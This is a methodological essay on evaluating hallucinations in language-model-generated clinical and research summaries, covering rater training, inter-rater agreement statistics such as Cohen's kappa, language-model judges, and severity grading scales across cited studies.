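Even a definition that seems clear may not settle how to label a correct calculation or a pair of swapped digits. In training, raters label a batch of such cases separately, compare their answers and write a rule for each disagreement. They then test the rules on a new batch. Without this step, each rater makes up their own rules, so their disagreements are systematic rather than random.

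Raters can misread even a yes-or-no label. In *Key aspects of fine-tuning and applying LLM-as-a-judge* (Borisov, Burtsev and colleagues, 2026), radiologists scored 180 summaries of patients' records, 30 from each of six models. A hallucination score of 1 meant that the summary contained information absent from the record, and 0 meant that it did not. Llama 3.3 70B, which got the best marks for relevance and structure, averaged 0.90, while Llama 3.1 8B, which got the lowest or joint lowest marks on everything else, averaged 0.60. The best summaries may have contained the most hallucinations, but it seems at least as likely that some raters took 1 for the good score. A few practice cases would have shown whether raters understood the scale.

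### Two independent raters and a third

Two raters should label the same cells without seeing each other's labels. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, sets a minimum of two independent experts per review. With only one rater, nobody can tell how much the labels reflect that rater's habits. Borisov and colleagues had groups of three radiologists agree on one score for each summary, which reduces the effect of individual habits but doesn't record how far the three differed.

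Raters should also not know which model produced which table. Jiang, Sun and Chen (2026), in *Benchmarking publicly accessible large language models for English-language patient-facing acute pancreatitis information*, removed the models' names from 120 answers before two gastroenterologists rated them. Models have recognisable styles, so the researchers later asked both doctors to guess which of the five models had written each of 20 answers. The doctors were right in 11 of 40 guesses, and chance would give about 8. The test was small, but it gives little reason to think the doctors could identify the models by style.

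A third expert settles disagreements between the two raters. In the pancreatitis study, this expert saw both ratings and assigned the final one without a discussion or a vote. If there are several types of error, the third expert may prefer a type that neither rater chose, so the protocol should state whether that is allowed. Agreement has to be calculated from the two original sets of labels, as it was in this study, because the third expert's decisions leave only one set.

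### Correcting the reference

People make extraction errors too, so raters will find cells where the source supports the model's value and not the one in the reference table. They should correct the reference and rescore every model against the new version, because otherwise they will record correct values as errors. Correcting the reference only while checking one model gives that model an advantage over the others.

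Raters usually check the source only where the model's value and the reference differ. An error that appears in both therefore goes uncorrected unless someone also checks a random sample of the matching cells.

### A worked case: 36 studies on sepsis

Oami and colleagues followed most of these steps. In May and June 2024, they had GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro fill in tables from 36 studies that a Japanese guideline had used to answer five questions about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each session covered 504 background cells (14 per study) for facts such as the design and participants, and 208 outcome cells for results such as deaths. Each model had three sessions, with three versions of the prompt. The human review lasted until January 2026, and by then all three models were out of date.

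Two reviewers independently compared each cell with the reference table made by at least two people, and a third reviewer resolved disagreements. They recorded the type of each error as missing, incorrect, fabricated or other, and separately graded it as major or minor. Separate labels are sensible because a missing death count may matter more than an invented detail about the hospital.

The counts below are for the original prompt in the first session, added up over the three models.

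| Cells | Missing | Incorrect | Fabricated | Other | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 74 | 64 | 14 | 12 | 164 |
| Outcomes | 224 | 17 | 5 | 5 | 251 |
| **Total** | **298** | **81** | **19** | **17** | **415** |

Fabricated values made up 4.6 per cent of the errors, or 0.9 per cent of the 2,136 cells. Across all three prompts, they made up 49 of 1,232 errors (4.0 per cent). The true number could be somewhat higher, because a background cell counted as free of error if about 80 per cent of its information was right, so a small invented detail in a long and otherwise correct cell could go uncounted.

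Eleven of the 19 fabricated values came from Gemini's background table. When the prompt also included an instruction to look for problems in the answer and improve it, that table had only one fabricated value. Averaged over the three sessions with the original prompt, fabricated values accounted for 14.4 per cent of Gemini's background errors, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0 to 38.1 per cent. The study is good evidence that these models omitted far more than they fabricated, but it does not reliably show which model fabricated the most.

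The two reviewers agreed as follows:

| Model | Background cells | Outcome cells |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89.9% | 75.8% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 94.6% | 84.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 95.9% | 87.2% |

These figures measure agreement only on whether a cell contained an error. If one reviewer called a value incorrect and the other called it fabricated, they still counted as agreeing. The reviewers could have disagreed about the type of all 19 fabricated values without changing any number in the table. The study's definition of fabricated data is circular, which could easily have led to such disagreement. The 4.6 per cent figure came from a careful process, but its reliability is unknown.

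### What most evaluations leave out

Oami and colleagues reported more than is usual in the field. *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?* (Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 64 human evaluations of hallucination from 61 papers, published between 2019 and 2024 at leading conferences and in two journals on language processing. Almost half were about summarisation, and nearly all the rest also concerned prose.

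Twenty-four of the evaluations used a single category for hallucination, so the label could not separate misreadings from inventions. Another 20 distinguished several types or degrees, and five gave no definition. One scoring rule gave a 1 to any output with a single mistake, with the note that "gibberish also gets this".

Twenty-seven of the 64 gave no figure for agreement between raters. Among the 37 that did, Schmidtová and colleagues classed agreement as high in 20, medium in 15 and low in only 2. Low figures are rare more plausibly because researchers tend not to publish them, a possibility Schmidtová and colleagues raise, than because raters nearly always agree about hallucinations. They urge journals and conferences not to reject a paper for low agreement if its raters were properly prepared, since some tasks are ambiguous.

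However, preparation was rare. Guidelines for raters were available for 46 of the evaluations, but only six gave the raters examples. Seven evaluations reported a pilot study, and three reported training.

Typical practice may be worse than these numbers suggest, because Schmidtová and colleagues probably picked researchers with an unusual interest in the subject. They ranked papers by how often each mentioned hallucination and human evaluation, then read the top 150. They also did not measure how well independent coders would have agreed. One person coded each paper, and two others rechecked the results.

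### Why 99 per cent agreement can be poor

Raw agreement is the share of cells that two raters label the same way. It is misleading when the label is rare, because the raters agree on all the cells that neither of them marks. Suppose that two raters each check 1,000 cells, that each marks 10 as hallucinated and that they have 5 of these in common:

| | Rater B marks it | Rater B does not |
|---|---|---|
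| **Rater A marks it** | 5 | 5 |
| **Rater A does not** | 5 | 985 |

The two raters agreed on 990 of the 1,000 cells, or 99 per cent. But half of the cells that either rater marked as hallucinated were fine according to the other.

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that would arise by chance:

Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Each rater marks 1 per cent of the cells. If they picked those cells at random, both would mark a given cell with probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, and both would leave it unmarked with probability 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801. Chance agreement is the sum, 0.9802. Observed agreement is 0.99, so kappa is (0.99 − 0.9802) / (1 − 0.9802) = 0.49, about halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

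| Cells marked by both raters | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 6 | 99.2% | 0.60 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.49 |
| 0 | 98% | −0.01 |

If two raters each mark 10 of 1,000 cells as errors and never pick the same cell, they still agree on 98 per cent of the cells. If they share 5 of their 10 marks, scoring rater B's marks against rater A's gives an F1 of 2 × 5 / (2 × 5 + 5 + 5) = 0.5. For rare labels, kappa is nearly the same as this F1, because F1 also ignores the cells that neither rater marked.

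One more shared cell would raise kappa from 0.49 to 0.60, so a kappa based on ten marks per rater is very imprecise. The four counts in the first table are more useful than any single coefficient because readers can use them to calculate whichever coefficient they prefer.

Raw agreement and kappa also differ in real data. When Peisakhovsky and colleagues had two people annotate the same 150 examples, raw agreement was 88 per cent and kappa was 0.73. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared a person's labels with a language model's. The two agreed on 96.8 per cent of paper titles and 89.2 per cent of author names, but kappa was lower for titles (0.54) than for authors (0.80), presumably because nearly all the titles had the same label.

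Oami and colleagues reported only raw agreement, but a rough kappa can be calculated by assuming that each reviewer found errors at about the rate in the final labels. Claude 3 Sonnet had errors in 19.3 per cent of its outcome cells, so chance agreement would be 0.807² + 0.193² = 0.69, and the observed agreement of 84.6 per cent corresponds to a kappa of about 0.5. The same calculation gives kappas between roughly 0.5 and 0.8 for the other five agreement figures. These values are respectable but less impressive than the raw percentages, and they measure only agreement on whether a cell contains an error.

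Agreement on the type of error needs a separate figure, calculated over the cells that both raters consider wrong, and it can be much lower. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), a benchmark of hallucinations in computer code, compared a language model's labels with human ones for 138 responses. The labels matched on the outcome, such as a hallucination or a refusal, in 94 per cent of responses. Among the 42 that both the model and the humans labelled as hallucinations, they matched on the type in only 67 per cent. The 94 per cent overstates the agreement, because the researchers first re-examined their own labels wherever the model disagreed.

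### Two labels with one meaning

Raters can also agree reasonably well on labels that don't distinguish anything. In April 2026, Jiang and colleagues asked five models 24 questions a patient might have about acute pancreatitis, inflammation of the pancreas. The models were Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.3, GPT-5.4 Thinking, Qwen3.6-Max-Preview and DeepSeek-V3.2. Two gastroenterologists rated each answer for factual inaccuracy and, separately, for clinical hallucination.

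Factual inaccuracy meant statements that were clinically incorrect, misleading or at odds with guidelines. Clinical hallucination meant fabricated claims, unsupported certainty, unverifiable evidence, or recommendations that conflicted with guidelines but appeared reliable. These definitions overlap heavily. For example, if a model had confidently recommended antibiotics for every patient (none of the five did), the advice would have counted as both, because it conflicts with guidelines.

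The doctors found inaccuracies in 16 of the 120 answers and also found hallucinations in 16. The two counts match for each model too, with 9 of each for DeepSeek, 5 for Qwen, 1 for Gemini, 1 for Grok and none for GPT-5.4. The same 16 answers very probably received both labels, though the totals alone don't prove it. The second label therefore seems to have added almost nothing to the first, as one would expect from the definitions.

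This cannot be seen in the agreement figures. Before the third doctor's decisions, kappa was 0.59 for the presence of an inaccuracy and 0.61 for the presence of a hallucination. Kappa measures whether two people use a label in the same way, so it cannot show whether the two labels differ from each other. Researchers can check this by counting how many items received both labels, only one, or neither. If hardly any items received just one, the definitions need rewriting.

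The models answered these questions without a source document, so the four rules for structured summaries do not apply directly. Raters could instead call a claim a hallucination only if it refers to something that does not exist, such as an invented trial or guideline, and call any other false claim an inaccuracy. They would also have to label each claim separately, because one answer can contain both a hallucination and an inaccuracy, and a label for the whole answer would not show which claim it referred to. For a structured summary, the simplest safeguard is to have raters give each wrong value exactly one type.

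### Using language models as judges

Expert labelling is slow, so researchers increasingly have a language model do it and ask people to check a sample of its labels. The strength of this check depends on which sample the researchers choose.

Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2026), in *Paper Reconstruction Evaluation*, gave AI agents a short overview of a published research paper, along with its tables, figures and references, and had them write the paper again. GPT-5.4 then split the new version into claims and marked each as supported by the original, neutral or contradictory, with contradictions divided into major and minor. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rechecked the contradictions against the original paper's files. The researchers then examined 97 claims labelled "major contradictory" and confirmed 96 per cent as real contradictions or fabrications.

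This is strong evidence that a major contradiction reported by the judges is usually a real error, but it does not show how many errors they missed. The 96 per cent figure would be the same even if the papers behind those 97 claims had contained 200 major errors, of which the judges would have found fewer than half. Miyai and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only precision, because finding every hallucination by hand would take too long.

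They also argue that precision is enough for comparing models, which holds only if the judges miss a similar share of every model's errors. GPT-5.4 was both the first judge and one of the writers. Its papers had the fewest hallucinations, averaging 3.0 compared with 10.4 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 working alone. The second judge could clear claims that GPT-5.4 had flagged but could not add any that GPT-5.4 had missed. GPT-5.4 may well be the more accurate writer, but the check can't rule out that it was lenient with its own work.

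The "neutral" label covers reasonable details that the original paper neither contains nor contradicts. Many of these would be hallucinated values under the absence rule, but the count excludes them.

Rao and Callison-Burch tested bibliographic records, which are closer to a structured summary. They asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, all with web search, for the records of 931 papers, and scored nine fields such as author, year and page numbers. A program classified about 94 per cent of the fields by matching them with the reference records. A smaller model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, classified the rest. It first labelled a value partly correct if it overlapped meaningfully with the right one. It then labelled the remaining values substituted if they clearly came from another paper, and fabricated if they didn't.

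A person then answered the same two questions about 521 of the judged fields, including some from later experiments with a lookup tool. The judge and the person agreed on 80.4 per cent of these fields, with a kappa of 0.67.

| Judge's label | Person: fabricated | Person: partly correct | Person: substituted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated | 98 | 44 | 16 | 158 |
| Partly correct | 1 | 252 | 12 | 265 |
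| Substituted | 13 | 16 | 69 | 98 |

The person confirmed only 98 (62 per cent) of the 158 values that the judge had labelled as fabricated. The judge rarely missed a fabrication in this sample, but it applied the label far too often.

Much of the excess comes from the field for publication type. The judge treated every wrong type as fabricated, while the person followed a guideline that related types, such as a journal article and a conference paper, are partly correct. This accounts for 37 of the 102 disagreements, and one sentence in the judge's instructions might have prevented them. Rao and Callison-Burch attribute another 29 to papers' identifiers, where they say the judge chose "substituted" and the person "partly correct". But the table has only 16 cases of that kind in total, so the explanation cannot cover all 29. Only one person relabelled the fields, so nobody knows whether two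 people would have agreed any better.

Neither check shows how many errors a judge misses. Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026) measured this for six open-weight models in *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, using German letters to cancer patients in which experts had marked the harmful errors. Depending on the model and the prompt, the judges found between 13 and 90 per cent of these errors. The judge that found 90 per cent had the lowest overall agreement with the experts, 0.52 on a chance-corrected scale similar to kappa, compared with a median of about 0.84. Most passages probably contained no harmful error, so a judge that flagged very little would agree with the experts most of the time.

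Model judges also tend to miss hallucinated values that are true but absent from the source. Peisakhovsky and colleagues used four models from 2024 to find unsupported statements in summaries, and the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached an F1 of 0.67. All four missed this kind of error most often. The researchers suggest that a model accepts such a detail because it matches what the model learned in training. In a structured summary, for example, a judge may accept the name of a well-known trial's funder because it learned the name in training, even though the trial report omits it.

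To estimate how many errors a judge misses, people have to read a random sample of the cells it passed. The sample has to be large because errors are rare, which is also why raw agreement is misleading. If one in every hundred passed cells holds a hallucinated value, a sample of 300 will contain about three.

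## How severity is graded, and whether hallucinations are graded worse

Labelling a value as hallucinated identifies the type of error but not how much it matters, so researchers also grade severity. An invented name for a trial's statistician does little damage, whereas a dose copied from the wrong line can change a patient's treatment. Researchers' severity scales measure different things, which is one reason studies disagree about whether hallucinated values are worse than other errors.

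### Distance, consequence and detectability

An error can look serious because of any of three properties:

- **Distance:** how far the value is from the true one.
- **Consequence:** what could happen if somebody relies on the value.
- **Detectability:** how likely somebody is to notice the error before relying on it.

An error that is severe by one of these properties is often mild by another. If a model gave the mean age in the invented trial as 540 instead of 54, the distance from the true value would be huge, but nobody would believe the figure. Entering 59 patients in the drug arm instead of 61 is an error of only 3 per cent, but nothing about the number looks wrong. A reader might notice it if the table also gave 59 for the placebo arm, because the two arms would then add up to 118 patients instead of 120. Distance can't be measured for the invented funder, because the report gives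 no true value to compare it with.

In failure mode and effects analysis, a method from engineering, analysts list the ways a process can fail, then score each one separately for severity, frequency and detectability, meaning the chance of catching it in time. In *Data-driven FMEA approach for hazard identification and risk evaluation in digital health*, all three scores run from 1 to 10. Confusingly, a high detectability score means the failure is hard to detect.

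*Evaluating Patient Safety Risks in Generative AI* (Bednarczyk, Zaghir and colleagues, 2026) adapted the method to discharge summaries written by a language model. A panel of eight experts defined 14 kinds of failure and a five-point scale for each score. Reviewers applied them to 36 summaries that GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from 2025, had written from hospital records in Geneva. By the second round, the reviewers reached good agreement on severity and detectability, and moderate to substantial agreement on the kind of failure. This suggests trained people can grade severity consistently. However, the 36 summaries covered only four patients, so the reviewers could get used to the same cases.

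Severity and detectability scores are not fully independent. *A method for empirically validating FMEA RPN scores*, a radiotherapy paper, cites guidance that a failure's severity may differ if staff detect it. Scales for language model errors usually avoid this problem by having graders judge what would happen if nobody corrected the error, so the grade does not reflect how easy the error is to detect.

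### Major and minor errors in systematic reviews

Later evaluators have borrowed a classification from Gartlehner, Kahwati and colleagues (2023), in *Data Extraction for Evidence Synthesis Using a Large Language Model*. They had Claude 2, a model from 2023, extract 16 facts from each of ten trials of psoriasis drugs, and sorted its errors into four classes:

- **Major error:** could lead to wrong conclusions if nobody corrects it, such as a gross miscalculation or data in the wrong place.
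- **Minor error:** lowers the quality of the data without seriously affecting their usefulness, such as a rounding error.
- **False data:** data that the model seems to have fabricated, also labelled "hallucination".
- **Missed data:** data that the source contains and the model left out.

The classes mix grades of severity ("major" and "minor") with kinds of error ("false" and "missed"), so an invented value that changes a review's conclusions is both "major" and "false". The examples also mix the size of an error with its effect on the conclusions, but a gross miscalculation in a field that nobody analyses may have no effect.

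Claude 2 made six errors in 160 fields, of which four were missed values, one was minor and one was major. Gartlehner's slides about the study, *AI data extraction*, describe the major error as a wrong dose together with made-up data for a treatment group. Because the classes overlap, this error was counted as major and the class for false data was empty, although the model had made up data.

Precision had the same limitation. Gartlehner and colleagues counted a false positive only when the model made up data for a field that had none in the source, and counted all other wrong values as false negatives. Only three fields had no data in the source, and Claude 2 correctly reported this for all three. Precision was therefore 151/151, or 100 per cent, although two of the values the model entered were wrong. Counting those two as false positives, as is usual, would have given 151/153, or 98.7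 per cent.

There were too few errors for the grades to show how serious Claude 2's mistakes usually were. The researchers repeated the extraction twice after four weeks and found five errors in one run and eight in the other, mostly in different fields from the original errors.

*Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025), a much larger comparison, used the same distinction between major and other errors. It followed six systematic reviews while they were in progress, and compared data extracted by a version of Claude (2.1, 3 Opus or 3.5 Sonnet, from 2023 and 2024) and checked by a person with data produced entirely by people. The adjudicators who compared the results did not know which process had produced which data.

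| | AI-assisted | Human only |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect, out of 9,341 data elements | 9.0% | 11.0% |
| Major errors, out of 9,341 data elements | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Share of errors that were major | about 28% | about 25% |

The confidence intervals for major errors overlap (2.2 to 2.8 per cent and 2.4 to 3.1 per cent), so the AI-assisted process made about as many major errors as the human one. It also saved a median of 41 minutes per study. The errors were counted after a person had checked the model's work, so the model alone probably made more. The rates also combine all kinds of error, so they don't show whether hallucinated values were more often major than misread ones.

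### Scales for clinical notes

In clinical notes, the severity of an error usually depends on whether it could affect the patient. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) calls an error major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or management if left uncorrected, and minor otherwise.

They then grade the consequences of major errors on a second scale, which follows the rules for certifying medical devices. Its five levels are minor, significant, considerable, major and catastrophic, and each level depends on the injury and how many patients suffer it. One patient's death is "major", while "catastrophic" requires death or permanent incapacity in several patients, so an error in one patient's note can hardly reach the top level. "Major" also means something different on each scale, so anyone reporting results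 should name the scale.

Williams and colleagues used a finer scale for their emergency department summaries. They adapted it from one that the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality provides for incidents in hospitals. The original grades the harm that an incident caused, while the adapted version grades the harm that an error could cause:

| Score | Potential effect |
|---|---|
| 0 | No harm |
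| 1 | Emotional distress or inconvenience |
| 2 | Additional treatment |
| 3 | Temporary harm |
| 4 | Permanent harm |
| 5 | Lifelong injury or disfigurement |
| 6 | Severe permanent harm |
| 7 | Death |

This scale measures only consequences, which makes it clearer than one that also uses distance. But levels 4 and 5 both include lifelong injury, so raters may struggle to choose between them. It also rates how bad the outcome could be, but not how likely it is. Averaging the scores treats all the steps between levels as equal. Two errors scored 1 and 7 have the same mean as two errors scored 4, although most doctors would worry more about the first pair because it includes a possible death.

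Other evaluators grade the whole summary. In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, raters scored notes from 1 to 5 for qualities such as completeness, correctness and patient safety. The model's notes averaged 4.52 for correctness and 4.06 for patient safety, compared with 4.90 and 4.50 for physicians' notes. Both kinds of note scored lower for safety than for correctness, perhaps because a correct note can still omit something important.

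Such ratings can show which notes are better overall, but not which errors lowered the score. A table with 50 cells could score a 4 because of several trivial errors or one dangerously wrong dose.

### Six labels at the UK Health Security Agency

Simmons and colleagues built on the classification from the Claude 2 study when they tested Llama 3 70B, a 2024 model, at the UK Health Security Agency. The model filled 173 fields from 24 articles on measures against COVID-19, such as testing, contact tracing and lockdowns. Two reviewers independently compared each field with a published review and then agreed on one of six labels, with a third reviewer present to resolve disagreements. They also judged whether the output was acceptable in a real review.

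| Label | Meaning | Fields | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | The right answer | 72 (42%) | Always |
| Minor error | A slight misrepresentation or gap that doesn't affect the review's results | 48 (28%) | If a person might make the same mistake and nobody would misinterpret the data |
| Major error | A complete misrepresentation that seriously damages the review | 37 (21%) | Never |
| Missing data | No value extracted | 8 (4.6%) | Not if a person could have extracted it |
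| Not stated in article | The article doesn't state the information | 6 (3.5%) | If the model inferred the right answer or reported that there was none |
| Hallucination | Invented data from nowhere in the article | 2 (1.2%) | Never |

The reviewers accepted 118 of the 173 outputs (68 per cent). These were the 72 accurate ones and 46 of the 62 they had labelled as minor errors, missing data or not stated.

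Acceptability differs slightly from severity because it also depends on whether a person might have made the mistake. If a study took place in Glasgow and the model gave the location only as a city in Scotland, the error was minor. An equally harmless but stranger answer could be unacceptable because a human reviewer would be unlikely to give it.

Acceptance was 92 per cent for the study's objective and its setting, but only 50 per cent for outcomes and 46 per cent for interventions. Outcomes and interventions also accounted for 21 of the 37 major errors. The reviewers noticed that the model sometimes filled these fields with text from an article's introduction or discussion, including interventions that the study had not assessed. Many of the major errors were therefore probably real text in the wrong place, which was a much bigger problem than the two hallucinations.

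Another run might have produced different errors. The researchers had the model fill 116 of the fields ten times each, and on average 7.1 of the ten answers were identical. The average was lower for interventions (5.2) and outcomes (5.5). Some of the variation was only in wording, but a grade based on a single run is least dependable for these two types of field, which also had the most major errors.

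### Whether a hallucination is always unacceptable

Reviewers using this scheme gave each field only one label, with hallucination as an alternative to major and minor error, so they could not record whether a hallucination was major or minor. The labels can also overlap, because one example of a major error is an intervention that the article did not evaluate. If the model had invented that intervention, the error would also be a hallucination.

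The first good argument for the rule that a hallucination is never acceptable is that hallucinations erode trust. Piya and Beheshti (2026) argue in *AgenticSum* that unsupported statements in clinical summaries erode clinicians' trust, although they offer this as background and do not measure it. The argument is plausible for tables too, because a reader who finds an invented value has reason to doubt every cell they haven't checked, whereas a swapped digit would make them look out for more slips.

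How much harm an invented value does is also partly luck. A model that makes up a harmless detail when a field is unanswerable may do the same when the field is a dose. Treating every invented value as a failure, whichever field it affects, draws attention to the model's tendency to invent values.

Another argument for grading hallucinations as worse is that human extractors rarely invent values. If a model replaces one of two reviewers, the remaining reviewer may look only for the mistakes that people usually make. However, even if people seldom make up a number on purpose, Long and colleagues found that they do produce unsupported values.

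Hallucinated values may also be harder or easier to notice than misread ones, depending on how people check the table. To someone without the source, a made-up mean age looks as plausible as a real one. Someone who checks the source will often find no match for a made-up value, but will find a figure taken from the wrong study arm and can mistake that match for confirmation. Difficulty of detection therefore doesn't justify treating every hallucination as worse than every misreading.

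One reason to grade each hallucination individually is that their consequences differ. An invented instruction to return if symptoms get worse may be sensible advice, while an invented diagnosis can lead to the wrong treatment. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, the reporting checklist for medical summaries, records its expert panel's agreement that studies should assess both how often hallucinations occur and their clinical impact. If every hallucination automatically receives the worst grade, researchers can't use the results to find out whether hallucinations are worse than other errors.

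Rejecting every hallucination automatically also makes any problem with the definition more serious. In *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer of Patients*, raters reviewed summaries of calls about moving heart-attack patients between hospitals. They labelled some inferences as hallucinations because nobody had stated them on the call, although they did not report the inferences as inaccurate. In one case, the model inferred hepatic encephalopathy, a brain disorder due to liver disease, from the patient's altered mental state and history of cirrhosis. Several times, the model also reported that a patient had received a drug that the doctor had only considered or had ready. A rule that always rejects hallucinations would reject the encephalopathy inference, while the false reports of treatment might still count as minor.

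Simmons and colleagues mostly avoid this problem because they can accept a correct inference under "not stated in article". Their rule also had almost no effect on the overall result, since accepting both hallucinations would have raised acceptability only from 68 to 69 per cent.

If reviewers record the kind of error and its severity separately, as Oami and colleagues did, they can reject every hallucinated value and still grade its severity.

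### Wrong statements compared with omissions

The largest set of severity grades comes from Asgari and colleagues. They used the June 2023 version of GPT-4 to write notes from transcripts of mock primary care consultations. They ran 18 experiments with 25 transcripts each, varying the prompt and the steps for writing the note. For each of the 450 notes, two doctors checked whether the transcript supported every sentence and whether the note had left out anything clinically relevant. A senior clinician settled their disagreements.

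| | Number | Rate | Major |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations | 191 | 1.47% of 12,999 note sentences | 84 (44%) |
| Omissions | 1,712 | 3.45% of 49,590 transcript sentences | 286 (16.7%) |

A hallucination was therefore more than twice as likely to be major as an omission. The totals cover some unusual conditions, such as notes that clinicians wrote and an experiment that started from a deliberately flawed note, but the difference also appears within single experiments. With one structured prompt, 4 of 9 hallucinations were major (44 per cent), compared with 24 of 138 omissions (17 per cent). When GPT-4 first had to extract a list of facts, 25 of 54 hallucinations (46 per cent) and 47 of 235 omissions (20 per cent) were major.

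These notes still had more than three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations, with averages of 0.64 and 0.19 per note. Someone who wanted to prevent as many major errors as possible should have started with the omissions, although an omission was less likely than a hallucination to be major.

The share of omissions that are major also depends on which omissions the doctors recorded. A consultation contains many small details, and if reviewers record every relevant one that is missing from the note, most omissions will be minor. Similarly, staff at the radiotherapy clinic in *A method for empirically validating FMEA RPN scores* recorded every inaccurate outline on a scan, even a single missing slice outside the area for treatment. Many of these errors had a severity of only 1 to 3, whereas published guidance gave 6.2 for this kind of failure. Asgari and colleagues would probably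 have recorded fewer omissions, and a higher share of major ones, if they had set a higher threshold.

All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, and the first prompts came from its note-writing product. The company stood to benefit from low error rates, but had no obvious reason to make hallucinations look worse than omissions.

The comparison doesn't show whether invented values are worse than misread ones, because Asgari and colleagues use the broad rule and count any sentence that the transcript doesn't support as a hallucination. Of the 191 hallucinations, 82 were fabrications, 56 turned a fact into its opposite, 33 mixed up unrelated topics and 20 added a cause that nobody had mentioned. Their result is evidence that a wrong statement is more likely to be serious than a missing one.

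### Inventions compared with misreadings

Nakano and Imura (2026), in *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation*, come closer to comparing invented values with misread ones. Their hospital in Kyoto uses a commercial service to draft rehabilitation summaries with nine fixed sections. The supplier does not disclose which language model the service uses. They checked 11 drafts against the patients' records, using the error types and the major/minor scale from Asgari and colleagues.

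| Type of hallucination | Major | Minor | Share major |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | 5 | 1 | 83% |
| Contextual | 5 | 7 | 42% |
| Causality | 0 | 1 | 0% |

The fabrications were mainly illnesses the patient did not have and diagnoses the model had inferred from symptoms. The contextual errors were mainly out-of-date information, such as an early test result that the summary presented as current. Most of these would be incorrect extractions under the absence rule, because the values were real but belonged to another time.

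Fabrications therefore look twice as serious as misplaced values, but the numbers are very small. If severity were unrelated to error type, at least five of the six fabrications would still be graded major about 12 per cent of the time. Eight of the 19 hallucinations also came from two patients. The two researchers graded the errors themselves and settled disagreements by discussion, so their views about fabrication could have influenced the grades. An invented illness is plausibly more serious than an old measurement, but this study can't establish the size of the difference.

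Williams and colleagues found the opposite order in their 100 emergency department summaries by the June 2023 version of GPT-4:

| Type of error | Number | Mean harm (0 to 7) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | 10 | 0.70 | 1.25 |
| Omission | 64 | 0.67 | 1.08 |
| Hallucination | 48 | 0.42 | 1.11 |

All three means are below 1, the score for distress or inconvenience, and the differences between them are too small to support a ranking. I calculated 95 per cent confidence intervals from these counts and standard deviations, treating the errors as independent. The interval is about −0.6 to 1.1 for the gap between inaccuracies and hallucinations and about −0.2 to 0.7 for the gap between omissions and hallucinations, so both include zero.

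The worst error, which scored 6, was a hallucination. GPT-4 wrote that a patient had vertigo, probably from a stroke, when the diagnosis was migraine. This error accounts for about 30 per cent of the harm points for all 48 hallucinations, and without it their mean would fall from 0.42 to 0.30. The only other errors that scored 4 or more were two omissions. One summary left out that staff had activated the hospital's emergency response for strokes, and another left out the pressure inside a patient's eye.

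Only one physician scored the errors, after the main study. Nobody knows whether a second physician would have given the same scores. The physician had also helped settle disagreements about the errors, and so may have known which ones were classed as hallucinations.

### Why the results differ

The disagreement comes partly from the definitions. If a note says a scan was normal when it was not, Asgari and colleagues count the error as a hallucination, but Williams and colleagues count it as an inaccuracy because the source contains the correct result. Asgari and colleagues considered such reversals the most worrying kind of hallucination. Moving them to another category, as the no-answer rule does, could easily make the remaining hallucinations look milder.

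The scales also set different thresholds, so the same hallucination can be graded serious in one study and nearly harmless in the other even if the doctors agree about it. In 11 cases, GPT-4 added specialist follow-up that nobody had arranged for the emergency patient. An unnecessary referral changes the patient's management, so it could be major on the scale that Asgari and colleagues used. On the harm scale, it might score only 0 or 1, because a wasted appointment is an inconvenience.

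Williams and colleagues included only patients whom the department had discharged, most of whom went home. Errors about patients on their way to intensive care might have had higher severity scores. Some of the invented advice was also standard for the patient's condition, so it could be appropriate even though the note did not mention it.

The redactions in the emergency notes also make the result harder to apply elsewhere. The 15 hallucinations that filled in redacted text include the most harmful one, the false report of a stroke, so the mean and worst scores could have differed with complete notes. When Williams and colleagues excluded these 15 errors and the invented follow-up and return advice, the share of error-free summaries rose from 33 to 47 per cent.

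In *A pilot feasibility study comparing large language models in extracting key information*, evaluators reviewed summaries of intensive care records written by GPT-4, ChatGPT and Llama 2. They found four hallucinations, all from GPT-4 and all of minor clinical significance. Four are too few to show that hallucinations are usually minor. If 44 per cent of hallucinations were major, as in the study by Asgari and colleagues, all four would still be minor about 10 per cent of the time.

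The better-supported finding is that wrong statements in clinical notes are more likely than omissions to be major errors. It is unclear whether an invented value is worse than a misread one. The two studies that allow a comparison gave opposite results, and they contain only 12 contextual errors and 10 inaccuracies to compare with the inventions.

### The same four errors in two uses

There may be no general answer, even with perfect definitions and thousands of errors to study, because severity depends on what the table is for. The four wrong values in the invented trial can illustrate this if we consider two uses of the table.

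The first use is a meta-analysis that pools pain scores from trials with up to 12 weeks of treatment. The team does not analyse the results by age or funder. The second is a quick overview for a doctor deciding which trials to read in full. One reasonable set of grades follows.

| Wrong value | Source gives | Meta-analysis | Quick overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 patients in drug arm | 61 | Minor: the trial's weight changes slightly | Minor: the trial is still about the same size |
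| 24 weeks of treatment | 12 weeks | Major: the team excludes the trial | Minor: the doctor sees the right length on opening the report |
| Mean age 45 | 54 | Minor: age is not part of the analysis | Minor: the patients are still middle-aged |
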